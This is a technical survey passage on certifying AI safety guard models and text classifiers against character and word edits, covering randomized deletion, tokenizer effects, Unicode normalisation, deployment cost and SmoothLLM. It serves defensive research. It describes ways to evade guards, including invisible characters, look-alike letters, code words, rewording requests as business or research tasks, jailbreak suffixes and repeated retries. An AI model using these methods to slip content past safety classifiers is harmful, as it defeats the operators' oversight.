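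This version also works when the harm depends on a single word. Suppose the guard flags a copy of a long message only if one particular word survives, which happens 10% of the time at p = 0.9. A majority vote would pass the message. A threshold of 5% flags it and keeps it flagged after up to six added words. The radius for arbitrary edits is zero, because the sender can change that word.

### The price in false alarms

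At a threshold of 5%, the operator flags a safe message if the guard wrongly flags as few as 5% of its copies. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of the copies of safe messages on average. Then at most 2% of safe messages can have half or more of their copies flagged, because otherwise the average would be above 1%. By the same reasoning, up to 20% can have at least 5% of their copies flagged. These are worst cases, and the actual rates depend on how the errors are spread over the messages. To guarantee that the 5% threshold flags at most 1% of safe messages, the operator would need a guard that wrongly flags no more than 0.05% of their copies on average.

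In their malware experiments with RS-Del, Huang and colleagues kept false alarms constant by making the base classifier less likely to flag each copy whenever they lowered the threshold. The table gives median certified radii in bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with false alarms held at 0.5% of benign files.

| Threshold | Radius, malicious files | Radius, benign files | Malicious files missed |
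|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 137 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 | 20 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 578 | 10 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 | 0 | 6.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% made the radius for malicious files about four times as large without increasing missed files or false alarms. Almost the only downside was a weaker guarantee for benign files. Below 1%, the radius for malicious files shrank again, probably because the base classifier had to be so strict that it missed more of their copies. The team set the false alarm rate on the same files they used for testing, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new files.

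Chat messages are unlikely to do as well, because their shortened copies contain so few words that a strict guard would probably pass many of the harmful ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied one-sided certificates to language models that act as safety detectors. They randomly replaced tokens instead of deleting them, averaged the detector's verdicts, and proved that the average stays above a threshold. On AdvBench, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. One based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a suffix. Both figures cover only substitutions, so they don't apply if the attacker inserts a token.

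## From characters to tokens, and what text normalisation can guarantee

The token radii at the end of the previous section are hard to compare with a sender's edits, which change characters. Changing one letter can change several tokens, so a certificate for two token edits may not cover even one wrong letter.

### How one letter breaks a token

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, which Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. A program builds the tokenizer by splitting a large body of text into single characters, finding the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, and adding a rule that joins them. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then applies the rules to new text in the order they were added.

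Suppose the list has only four rules. The table follows *water* and a misspelling through them.

| Rule | *water* | *wster* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | w, a, t, e, r | w, s, t, e, r |
| e + r | w, a, t, er | w, s, t, er |
| a + t | w, at, er | w, s, t, er |
| w + at | wat, er | w, s, t, er |
| wat + er | water | w, s, t, er |

One token has become four, so the token edit distance is four (one substitution and three insertions). A certificate of radius 3 in tokens doesn't cover this one-letter change. A Hamming certificate over tokens doesn't cover it at any radius, because the number of tokens has changed. Conversely, a radius of one token covers replacing *water* with *revolution*, if *revolution* is also a single token, which takes nine character edits.

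A language model's output depends on how a text is split into tokens as well as on its spelling. Steger and colleagues gave a small Llama model the same text split into different but equally valid tokens, and its accuracy fell by 29.8%. Someone who can only type text can't choose the split directly, but a typo can produce an unfamiliar one. Training on randomly varied splits made the models much less sensitive to them without adding computation at run time, but it does not certify their robustness.

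*When Is Noise Response Universal?*, from August 2026, measured the effect of typos on five tokenizers. Replacing 10% of the characters at random changed the token sequence by 66% to 86% of its length. Deleting 10% of the words changed it by 9% to 11%, which gives the factor of six to ten mentioned earlier. Part of this gap comes from the number of edits, since 10% of our 400-character message is 40 characters but only seven words. On average, one wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one missing word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Counting tokens also overstates the harm that typos do, because when a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the model's internal representation of the text about three times as far.

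*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenizers. It tested them on simple multiple-choice questions that most of the models could answer, then altered the text. When the English text contained typos, look-alike letters, scanning errors or odd spacing, the models lost 15% of their accuracy on average, from 10% with the best tokenizer to 19% with the worst. In the other four languages, the average loss was 21%. These models are not guards, but a guard built on a language model has the same kind of tokenizer.

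A model that reads single characters or bytes would avoid broken tokens, but the evidence that this makes it robust is mixed. In the August study, a character-level model kept 70% of its performance when 10% of the characters were wrong, compared with 49% to 55% for three models with ordinary tokenizers. In the TokSuite tests, a byte-level model lost 14% on the altered English questions, only slightly less than the average.

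### How far the damage can spread

A proof needs the maximum number of tokens that one edit could change, so an average is not enough. Nidhögg proved a limit for byte-pair encoding, quoted in an earlier section, of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits for a list of m merge rules. Under the condition given in that section, the tokenizer can apply each rule once, in order, across the whole text.

The proof follows two texts that are one edit apart through these steps. At every stage the two token lists consist of stretches that agree and clusters that differ. At the start there is one cluster, which contains the edited character. If there are c clusters, the next rule adds at most c + 1 differing tokens and at most one new cluster. After m rules, the number of differing tokens is therefore at most

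1 + 2 + 3 + … + (m + 1) = (m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

With one rule the limit is 3, and a text can reach it. If the only rule joins *w* and *e*, then *we* is one token and *wxe* is three.

For GPT-2's 50,000 rules, this limit is the 1.25 billion token edits given earlier. Only a rule that joins a piece to an identical copy of itself, such as *l* + *l*, can create a new cluster. GPT-2 has 244 such rules, so a more careful count lowers the limit to 12,270,111, which is still useless for a message of 400 characters. A cleverer proof for rule lists in general wouldn't help much, because Nidhögg also constructs lists for which one edit changes about m²/10 tokens, or 250 million for a list as long as GPT-2's.

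In practice the damage stops much sooner, because tokenizers cut the text into pieces, mostly at spaces, before they apply any merge rule. As *TokEval* (2026) explains, no rule can join characters across such a cut. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) examines six splitting patterns from current tokenizers and finds that in all of them, a letter followed by a space ends a piece, whatever text comes before it. A typo inside one word therefore can't affect the tokens of the next.

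This gives a much better limit for byte-level tokenizers such as GPT-2's, where each token contains at least one byte. A five-letter English word takes six bytes with the space before it, and a new character from any script adds at most four, so one edit inside the word can change at most ten tokens. For a twelve-letter word the limit is 17. Deleting a space can affect the tokens of both neighbouring words. By this argument, a token certificate would need a radius of at least 17 to cover any single character edit in ordinary English, and it would have to allow insertions. The detectors in the previous section had average radii of 2.02 and 6.41 tokens, for substitutions only.

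The argument depends on spaces. Nidhögg points out that a piece can be any length, so if a sender types the whole message without spaces, the limit grows to the length of the message. Some splitting rules also cut inside words. GPT-4o's rule starts a new piece at a capital letter, so *waTer* becomes *wa* and *Ter*, and no merge rule can rejoin them.

Other tokenizers always take the longest token that matches the upcoming text. For these, *Certified Splitting* (Nidhögg, 2026) proves that replacing one byte moves token boundaries only between two fixed points, one on each side of the edit. A token must begin at each fixed point whatever the surrounding text is, and a program can find these points from the token list alone. But some token lists allow arbitrarily long gaps between these points.

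### From words to characters

Certificates that count edits in words don't depend on the tokenizer, because the texts are compared before tokenization. For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues split texts at whitespace, so a word is any unbroken run of non-whitespace characters, including punctuation. The next table shows how many word edits each kind of character edit amounts to.

| Character edit | Example | Word edits |
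|---|---|---|
| Add, remove or replace a character inside a word | *water* → *wster* | 1 |
| Add a space inside a word | *water* → *wa ter* | 2 |
| Replace a letter inside a word with a space | *water* → *wa er* | 2 |
| Remove a space between words | *tap water* → *tapwater* | 2 |
| Replace a space with a letter | *tap water* → *tapxwater* | 2 |
| Add a space next to another space | | 0 |

Adding a space inside a word splits it in two, which takes two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. No single character edit takes more than two word edits, so a certified radius of R word edits covers any R/2 character edits, rounded down. The median radius for spam with CERT-ED is 6, which covers any three character edits but not every set of four, because adding a space inside each of four different words takes eight word edits.

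The same radius covers far more character edits if the spaces stay where they are. It then covers any misspelling of up to six words, since each misspelled word counts as one edit however many of its letters change. More generally, the certificate holds if the number of misspelled words plus twice the number of altered spaces is at most R. This sum sometimes overestimates the number of word edits. Typing *water* as *w a t e r* adds four spaces, which count as eight edits, but turning one word into five takes only five.

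Converting from characters to words is much less favourable. Inserting a five-letter word and a space takes six character edits, so even a radius of 6 covers only short insertions.

### One label for every version

A sender who restyles every letter of a message changes all 70 words, far more than any of these radii cover. The operator can remove some of these changes before the text reaches the guard.

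Let N be a fixed procedure that rewrites a text x in a standard form, and let the guard receive only N(x). If N(x′) = N(x), the guard receives the same input for both texts, so any guard whose output doesn't vary at random gives them the same label. Certifying that label takes one run of the guard, however many edits separate x′ from x. For instance, if N turns capitals into small letters and the message contains 320 letters, one run certifies all 2³²⁰ (about 10⁹⁶) ways of capitalising it, but the guard can no longer distinguish *US* from *us*.

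*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory for classifiers that identify who wrote a piece of source code. The attacker can rewrite the code as often as they like without changing what it does, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. Two inputs belong to the same group if a chain of permitted changes, in either direction, connects them. A classifier is robust exactly when it gives every input in a group the same label. The normaliser N ensures this by replacing each input with one fixed member of its group. In the experiments, this raised accuracy under attack by as much as 70% over undefended classifiers, and training took less than 12 hours, compared with more than 20 days for training on attacks.

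The map also shows how much robustness reduces accuracy. A classifier is most accurate when it gives each group the label that is most often correct for its members. If the operator covers one more kind of change, two groups may merge. Accuracy stays the same if one label suits both groups. Otherwise, the classifier has to be wrong about many members of one of them.

A useful N can therefore cover only restricted kinds of change, not arbitrary character edits. A chain of single edits can turn any text into any other, so if N gives the same result for every two texts one edit apart, it gives the same result for all texts, and the guard labels them all alike.

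### Unicode, invisible characters and look-alikes

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has several ways to write text that looks the same. An *é* can be one character, or an *e* followed by a separate accent. A standard procedure called NFC converts both versions to the same form, and *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) applies it to all text. NFC loses almost no information, but it undoes few of the edits an attacker would want to make.

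A stronger procedure, NFKC, also turns decorative letters, such as bold or circled ones, into plain letters. Altıntaş and colleagues found that their models lost an average of 53% of their accuracy on text in such characters, more than with any other change they tested. The model whose tokenizer applies NFKC lost only 11%, while the other 13 lost between 51% and 61%. That model lost 12% on typos and other English noise, close to the average of 15%, because NFKC doesn't correct misspellings.

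Altıntaş and colleagues mention the drawback that this model can't represent or produce decorative characters. That hardly matters for a guard, which only has to classify text. But NFKC also turns 10² into 102, and a guard that checks chemistry or engineering questions may need to distinguish the two.

NFKC leaves many invisible characters in place, such as the zero-width space, which can divide a word without a visible gap. Deleting a fixed list of these characters before classification certifies the label against any number of insertions from that list. Some of them have legitimate uses, though, such as separating parts of a word in Persian or joining simple emoji into more complex ones. Deleting every accent mark that can attach to a letter would do more harm, because Unicode puts Hindi vowel signs in the same category and the guard would receive Hindi text without most of its vowels.

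Look-alike letters from other alphabets need a separate table, because NFKC keeps the Cyrillic *а* distinct from the Latin *a*. The certificate covers only the pairs in the table, but a longer table merges more words that differ in meaning. For example, mapping the digits 1 and 0 to *l* and *o* turns *101* into *lol*, and mapping *rn* to *m* turns *modern* into *modem*.

The operator also has to delete invisible characters before applying NFC. If one stands between an *e* and its accent, NFC can't combine them, and deleting it afterwards leaves two characters instead of the single character *é*.

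An operator can also normalise a message and then certify the result with random deletion. The word radius then has to cover only the changes that normalisation misses, but the operator must count those changes in the normalised text. One Arabic character expands under NFKC into a phrase of four words and 18 characters. Inserting it in the middle of a word is one character edit, but it becomes four word edits after normalisation, twice the maximum in the table above.

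### Grouping words with their misspellings

Typos are harder to normalise because the original word is often uncertain. N could be a spelling corrector, but an attacker can look for typos that it corrects to the wrong word. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead gives similar words the same code, so the classifier receives the same input for the typo and the original.

Their attacker can make one typo in every word of a text: add a lowercase letter, delete a character, replace a character with a letter, or swap two adjacent characters. The first and last characters of each word must stay the same. Under these rules, a film-review sentence has 10⁹⁷ possible versions on average.

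The method starts from the 100,000 most frequent English words in a large collection. If two words share a possible typo, they need the same code, because the guard can't determine which one the sender meant. For example, *bomb* and *bulb* can both become *bumb*, so a fully stable code has to treat them as the same word. Words can also be linked through a chain of other words. *At* and *about* have no typo in common, but they are in the same group because *at* shares the typo *aut* with *aunt*, and further links lead to *about*.

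Jones and colleagues therefore also built smaller groups, which keep frequent words apart but allow some typos to move a word into another group. A typo outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could come from. With these groups, 25% to 66% of texts, depending on the task, kept the same codes under all typos, so one run of the model certifies such a text. For the rest, the operator has to run the model on every possible combination of codes. On the tasks with the lowest and highest percentages, most texts had fewer than nine combinations.

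The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six language tasks. BERT is the classifier in every row. The last column is blank where there were too many versions to check.

| Method | No typos | Under an attack program | Under every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2 | 6.6 | |
| Training with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | |
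| Fully linked groups | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Smaller groups | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The groups reduced the accuracy lost to typos to a few points, and the main loss is now on clean text. With the smaller groups, accuracy on clean text fell by an average of 10.1 points, ranging from 3.9 on a paraphrase task to 15.5 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tasks concerned harmful text. A guard could sometimes use the surrounding words to tell *bomb* from *bulb*, but grouping removes distinctions between those words too.

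On film-review sentences, the smaller groups gave 80.7% accuracy under every permitted typo. The interval-trained network from 2019 was less accurate than that even on sentences without typos, and its attacker could make only three typos, each using a neighbouring key. Much of the advantage comes from BERT, which is a far better classifier than the small network that interval bounds required.

Grouping works better when fewer words collide. If the attacker can only rearrange a word's interior letters, two words need the same code only when they contain the same letters, like *form* and *from*. Accuracy with fully linked groups was then 81.4% under every rearrangement, while an attack program reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

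The guarantee for typos doesn't cover a changed first or last letter, a second typo in the same word, a digit in place of a letter, or an added or missing space. It can protect a sentence against 10⁹⁷ altered versions and still give a certified radius of zero character edits, because it doesn't cover even one edit to the first letter of a word.

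## Running a certificate on a deployed guard model

Most of the certificates described so far are for small networks, or for models that classify news items, reviews and spam. The guard models that companies run in 2026 are usually larger, take a written policy as input along with each message, and often check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it.

### What companies run

Lenin and colleagues compare HaloGuard 2.0, which has 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with open guards that have between 0.5 and 27 billion and whose weights anyone can download. Smaller guards exist, such as GLiGuard with 300 million parameters, but they have somewhat lower coverage and accuracy, according to *Opir* (2026), which presents another family of guards. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard that reads a text once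 and answers with a single token, "yes" or "no". Some competing guards write out their reasoning first, which makes every run slower.

HaloGuard 2.0 scores a reply token by token, so the operator can cut it off midway. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that also score replies this way. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer replies, it reads one window at the start and one at the end, which together cover about twice that length. On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, it can follow 64 replies at once and process about 2,700 tokens a second in total.

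On six public benchmarks, the guard wrongly flagged 912 of roughly 6,400 safe replies, or 14%. The rate was 4.9% on one benchmark and 27.0% on another. The benchmarks contain many borderline texts and some wrong labels, so the rate on everyday traffic should be much lower.

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for its classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the chatbot's computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations with Claude. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the added computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes, now checks all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier,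 a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The next table compares the stages of this work. Its last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons.

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
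| One classifier reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The figures in the last row come from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 and about 1,700 hours of paid attacks. A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal in every 2,000 exchanges.

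The team began classifying the prompt and reply together because attackers had asked Claude to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, which look harmless without the prompt. This complicates every kind of certificate because changing one letter in the prompt can change the chatbot's reply. A certificate that varies the prompt but holds the reply fixed doesn't cover the different replies that such edits can produce.

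### Proofs that need the weights

Interval and Lipschitz proofs need the guard's weights, which outsiders don't have for Anthropic's classifiers. Even Anthropic would have to do a very large calculation. The probe's score depends on the internal values of the chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a proof about the probe would have to bound those values too.

Open guards solve the problem of access but are still too large for the transformer bounds described earlier. Those bounds reached six layers, and HaloGuard 2.0 has 24. Eighteen of its layers also use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size running summary from token to token. The bounds were derived for standard attention, so someone would first have to work out new rules for these layers.

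### Five thousand runs for one message

Random deletion avoids these problems, but the CERT-ED procedure runs the model 5,000 times for each message. This takes five seconds on a machine that processes 1,000 texts a second. A service with a million messages a day would need 58 such machines running around the clock. Checking each message only once would take one machine about 17 minutes for the whole day's messages.

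Shorter copies reduce the computation somewhat. The 70-word message has about 100 tokens, and a copy that has lost 90% of its words has about 10, so the 5,000 copies contain about 50,000 tokens, 500 times the original. But the guard also has to process its policy. If the policy takes 400 tokens and the guard reprocesses it for every copy, the total is about two million tokens, or 4,100 times the 500 tokens of an ordinary check. Storing the guard's internal state after it processes the policy avoids this repetition and brings the factor back to about 500.

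Even a 500-fold increase in the guard's computation is far more than current systems allow for. Anthropic's 2025 system has a 23.7% overhead, so the increase would make the guard use over 100 times as much computation as the chatbot. The relative increase would be even larger for the 2026 system. Its probe now adds almost no computation because Claude is already processing the text, but Claude would have to process each shortened copy as a new text.

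A certificate for a two-stage guard has to cover both stages. If an edit lowers the probe's score enough, the exchange never reaches the second classifier, and a certificate for that classifier is irrelevant. Smoothing only the second classifier, which processes 5.5% of the traffic, might save money but would not protect against such edits.

Erase-and-check isn't a way out either, since covering three scattered characters in the 400-character message takes more than ten million runs.

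### A reply checked as it is written

Suppose a reply has 500 tokens and the guard checks it after each one. A streaming guard keeps its internal state, so it processes 500 tokens in all. If the operator drew 5,000 new copies at every check, the copies would contain about 63 million tokens, or 125,000 times as many.

The operator can reduce the computation by starting 5,000 copies at the beginning of the reply and extending them as it grows, adding each new word to about a tenth of them. This works because random deletion treats each word independently. By the end, the copies contain 250,000 tokens in total, again 500 times the ordinary number. At the speed that Lenin and colleagues measured, one reply would take 92 seconds of an H100's time instead of 0.2. This estimate is probably too high, because their time per step hardly rose between one stream and 64, and larger batches might be more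 efficient still.

Running more checks also makes an unlucky sample more likely. To have 95% confidence in all 500 checks together, the operator needs 99.99% confidence in each. This stricter requirement has little effect on the result. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies get the label "harmful", the lower limit on the true share falls from 94.3% to about 93.6%, and the radius is still five words.

One certified check is enough to guarantee that a harmful reply is still flagged after small edits. Suppose the vote flags the first 200 words with a radius of five. Any version of the reply within five word edits begins with a passage that is within five edits of those 200 words. A guard that checks after every word will examine that passage and flag it. A guard that checks only every 50 words may never examine exactly that passage, so the radius would also have to cover the mismatch. It is harder to certify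 that a safe reply stays unflagged, because every check has to be certified.

### Accuracy that operators can't spare

At its recommended deletion rates, CERT-ED lost between 0.2 and 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. Those losses are large compared with Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, though small compared with the false alarm rates on public benchmarks. If even the 0.2-point loss fell entirely on safe messages, refusals would rise to 0.25%. Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier refusal rate of 0.38% had made the system less practical to deploy. The operator could raise the threshold to avoid the extra refusals, but the guard would then miss more harmful messages.

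Deletion may also hurt a guard more than it hurts a spam filter. Lenin and colleagues note that harmful and harmless replies about weapons or drugs share most of their vocabulary, and differ in how specific and usable the instructions are. They tested their guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. The first version handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the reply. They needed about 106,000 additional training replies, built around such pairs, to correct this. A copy of a reply with only a tenth of its words usually keeps some of the topic but loses most of the detail, so a smoothed guard would probably go back to judging the topic.

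The training would take little compute. The two training phases of HaloGuard 2.0 took less than six hours on two H100s, and an operator could repeat them with randomly shortened texts. It is not yet known how much accuracy the resulting guard would keep, but an experiment could measure it.

### ProxC: a cheap test that is right on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a guarantee that takes less compute, called ProxC (short for proxy certificate). They run a full certificate on a few hundred sample texts, use the results to tune a test that takes little compute, and apply only that test to live traffic.

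In the main version, 50 random copies vote on the label. The test then draws one more copy and approves the label if the classifier's score for it on that copy exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by calibration:

- Collect n texts that are typical of the traffic. They don't need labels.
- Run the full certificate on each one at radius r. If it succeeds, no permitted edit can flip the label, so approving that text can't be a mistake.
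- Run the cheap test once on each remaining text and count every approval as a possible mistake.
- Choose the lowest threshold at which (possible mistakes + 1)/(n + 1) stays within a limit.

The limit must be stricter than the error rate the operator tolerates, because an attacker's edits can make approval more likely. For r inserted tokens and a deletion rate of p, Zargarbashi and colleagues multiply the tolerated rate by pʳ to get the limit. With a tolerated rate of 5%, p = 0.9 and r = 3, the limit is 3.6%, so 500 calibration texts may include at most 17 possible mistakes.

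The text experiment for ProxC used RoBERTa to classify AG-News items by topic, with CERT-ED as the full certificate and a tolerance of 5% false approvals. The table shows the percentage of news items each method approved.

| Radius in tokens | CERT-ED, any edits | ProxC, insertions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 4.5 |

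ProxC takes 51 runs per text, compared with 2,000 for the full certificate in the team's image experiments. The operator can also run the full certificate on any text that fails ProxC. If the full certificate again takes 2,000 runs, the approval rates in the table imply an average of about 620 runs per text at radius 1 and 1,540 at radius 3, so most of the reduction is lost by radius 3.

The insertion results have a more serious problem because the factor pʳ is correct for deletions but not for insertions. If an attacker deletes r tokens, a random copy of the original loses those same tokens with probability pʳ and is then a random copy of the altered text. Calibration on originals therefore gives information about every copy the altered text can produce. After an insertion, however, copies can contain tokens that appear in no calibration text. Suppose the classifier gives a high score to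 any copy that contains a certain rare word. Calibration can't detect this if the word is missing from the calibration texts. If an attacker inserts the word three times, at least one instance survives in 27% of copies at a deletion rate of 90%. The full certificate fails on 38% of the news items at radius 3, so false approvals could reach about 10% of all items, twice the tolerated rate.

With a correct bound and the same deletion rate, the limit for one insertion would fall only from 4.5% to 4.4%. The limit for two insertions would fall from about 4% to 1%, and for three, no threshold would satisfy the bound. The approval rates at radius 2 and above are therefore too high for a guarantee against insertions.

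### What an average guarantee leaves open

A guarantee like ProxC's, which holds only on average, is called marginal. A conditional guarantee would hold separately for each class of input, or for each input. In the team's tests on photographs of ten kinds of object, for example, the average rate of false approval was 2.8%, within the calibration limit of 2.97%. But among the approved photographs, the share of false approvals ranged from 3.8% for ships to 12.4% for deer.

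The operator could get a guarantee for harmful messages by calibrating on them alone, as Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest doing for each class, but this takes more examples. The operator would need at least 1,371 harmful calibration messages to limit false approvals to one in 1,000 with up to three deletions at p = 0.9.

The calibration messages would also have to resemble the harmful messages that arrive later. The proof applies only if each original text comes from the same source as the calibration texts and the attacker only edits it. But an attacker usually writes the whole message. They can search for a topic or style on which the test often makes mistakes, and once a message gets through, they can send it repeatedly. They can also retry a message that fails, because the test draws a new random copy each time. If a message has a 3% chance of false approval on each attempt, 30 attempts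 give a 60% chance that it is approved at least once.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC where a bounded number of mistakes is acceptable, such as when checking large datasets or monitoring robustness over time. It is therefore well suited to monitoring ordinary traffic, but not to blocking a determined attacker.

### SmoothLLM: a guarantee about fragile attacks

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and three colleagues introduced in 2023, protects a chatbot by making several copies of the prompt and randomly changing some characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, a classifier decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The certificate applies to attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request, and it assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of that string have changed.

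Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption with 500 harmful prompts on two 7-billion-parameter chatbots, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters but levelled off above zero. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed.

To estimate k and ε, they fitted a curve to the success rates. For Llama 2 and GCG, an attack that searches for a nonsensical string to add to the prompt, the success rate after k random changes was about

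0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The attack's success rate falls below 5% when k = 6 of its characters are changed. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. The chance that at least six changes land in the string is 97.8%, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. If the copies are independent, a vote over ten of them fails only about once in 50,000 attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra aimed for a defense success rate of 95%, which three copies would already exceed.

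The fitted curve averages over many attack strings, but the formula needs ε to hold for the particular string that arrives. If one string in 20 worked every time and the others never did, the average would also be 5%. A vote would then fail on that string however many copies it used, so the defence would succeed against only 95% of the strings, far below the calculated figure. The measured curve levels off above zero, as one would expect if some strings are hard to break.

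The result also depends on how SmoothLLM changes the prompt. When it changed a block of neighbouring characters, the fitted success rate levelled off at 4.3%. The fitted curve reaches 5% at 28 changed characters, more than the 24 that the worked case allows.

PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request until it works, resisted character changes better than GCG. Its prompts rely on meaning, which survives a few typos. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can use such attacks or search for strings that tolerate changes. The certificate does not cover attackers who adapt their string to the altered copies, so it is best read as a forecast of how the defense will perform against known attacks.

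### Certificates for actual guards

None of the papers named so far reports a certified radius measured in character edits for a guard model in commercial use. The closest results measure edits in tokens. Those for Chen and colleagues' detector, which is built on GPT-4o, cover only substitutions, and those for erase-and-check with Llama Guard cover only additions.

The computing time needed for certification explains much of this gap for live traffic, but not for a test set. Certifying 1,000 messages with 5,000 runs each would take 83 minutes at 1,000 texts a second, plus the time to train the guard on shortened texts. The operator would then have to deploy the smoothed guard.

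Enumeration could certify the deployed guard without retraining it. Checking every one-character edit of 1,000 messages as long as the 400-character one would take about 22 hours on the same machine. It would take less time for most open guards, because they process text from left to right and could reuse their internal state for the part before each edit. The results would be exact, but they would cover only one-character edits to messages in the test set.

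## What a small-edit guarantee is worth against larger changes and rewording

Suppose the operator has certified the flagged 70-word message against five word edits. A sender who starts from that message must then make at least six word edits to get it past the classifier. How much this protects the operator depends on whether a sixth edit is hard for the sender to make, and on whether the sender starts from that message.

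### The distance between two wordings

"Is it all right if I pay by card?" and "Do you take plastic?" mean the same thing. They share no words, so changing the first into the second takes nine word edits (four substitutions and five deletions). The character edit distance is 26, and the longer question has only 33 characters. Rewording this one short question therefore takes more word edits than CERT-ED's median certified radii, which were 2 to 8 words for much longer texts.

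A sender can exceed the guarantee without replacing every word of a longer message, which few would do. Five words are 7% of the 70-word message. Even the one-sided certificate, which needed a threshold of 5%, covers changes to at most 21 words, less than a third of the text.

A larger radius would not solve this. Any n-word text can be turned into any other text of the same length or shorter with at most n word edits, by replacing words and deleting any left over. To cover a rewording that shares no words with the original, a certificate would need a radius of n, and it would then cover every text of that length or shorter. A guard with such a certificate on a nine-word harmful request would also have to flag "Thank you for your help". Edit distance puts a rewording and a change of subject equally far away, so a proof that covers only the rewording needs a different measure of distance.

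### Starting from a text nobody has certified

A certificate for a flagged request covers only small edits to its text, so it doesn't cover the same request written afresh. If the guard wrongly labels the new wording safe, a certificate for that wording only proves that the guard would also label slightly edited versions of it safe.

Certified accuracy on a test set only accounts for attackers who edit the texts in that set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections, some of them harmless, and on 145 new prompts. More than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as a business or research task. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Across the ten models, the error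 rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and 76.6% on the research prompts, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% on the JailbreakBench categories.

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The new prompts differ from the public ones in subject as well as wording, which contributes to the gap. Young also suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. Some of the new labels are debatable too. For example, a guard could reasonably pass a prompt that asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. But small-edit certificates can't close the gap, whatever its size, because they protect the label "harmful" only on texts that the guard already flags.

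### Edits that anyone can see

Research on attacks against image classifiers usually requires the changes to be invisible, and much of the work on text adopted this requirement. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that this requirement makes little sense for security, because someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still be understood, and doesn't mind if the post looks odd. They therefore treat a small edit distance as less important than fooling the detector, keeping the meaning and needing few attempts. Their attack imitates what real posters do, such as breaking up words and adding unrelated friendly text. It needs only the detector's decisions, and it succeeded on 72.4% of hateful and other tweets with about 19 queries each.

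Only another language model has to understand a message sent to a chatbot, and some models can read very badly damaged text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of them, compared with 94.4% of the clean versions. With three invisible characters after each visible one, it solved 70.6%. Doing the same to the 400-character message would take 1,200 insertions, whereas a word radius of 6 covers any three character edits.

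Other models did much worse. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one inserted character and to 2.2% with three, and the Llama models could hardly read the text. Longer problems were harder to read through the noise. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones. This favours the attacker, because a guard is usually much smaller than the chatbot it protects, so the chatbot may be able to read a message that the guard can't.

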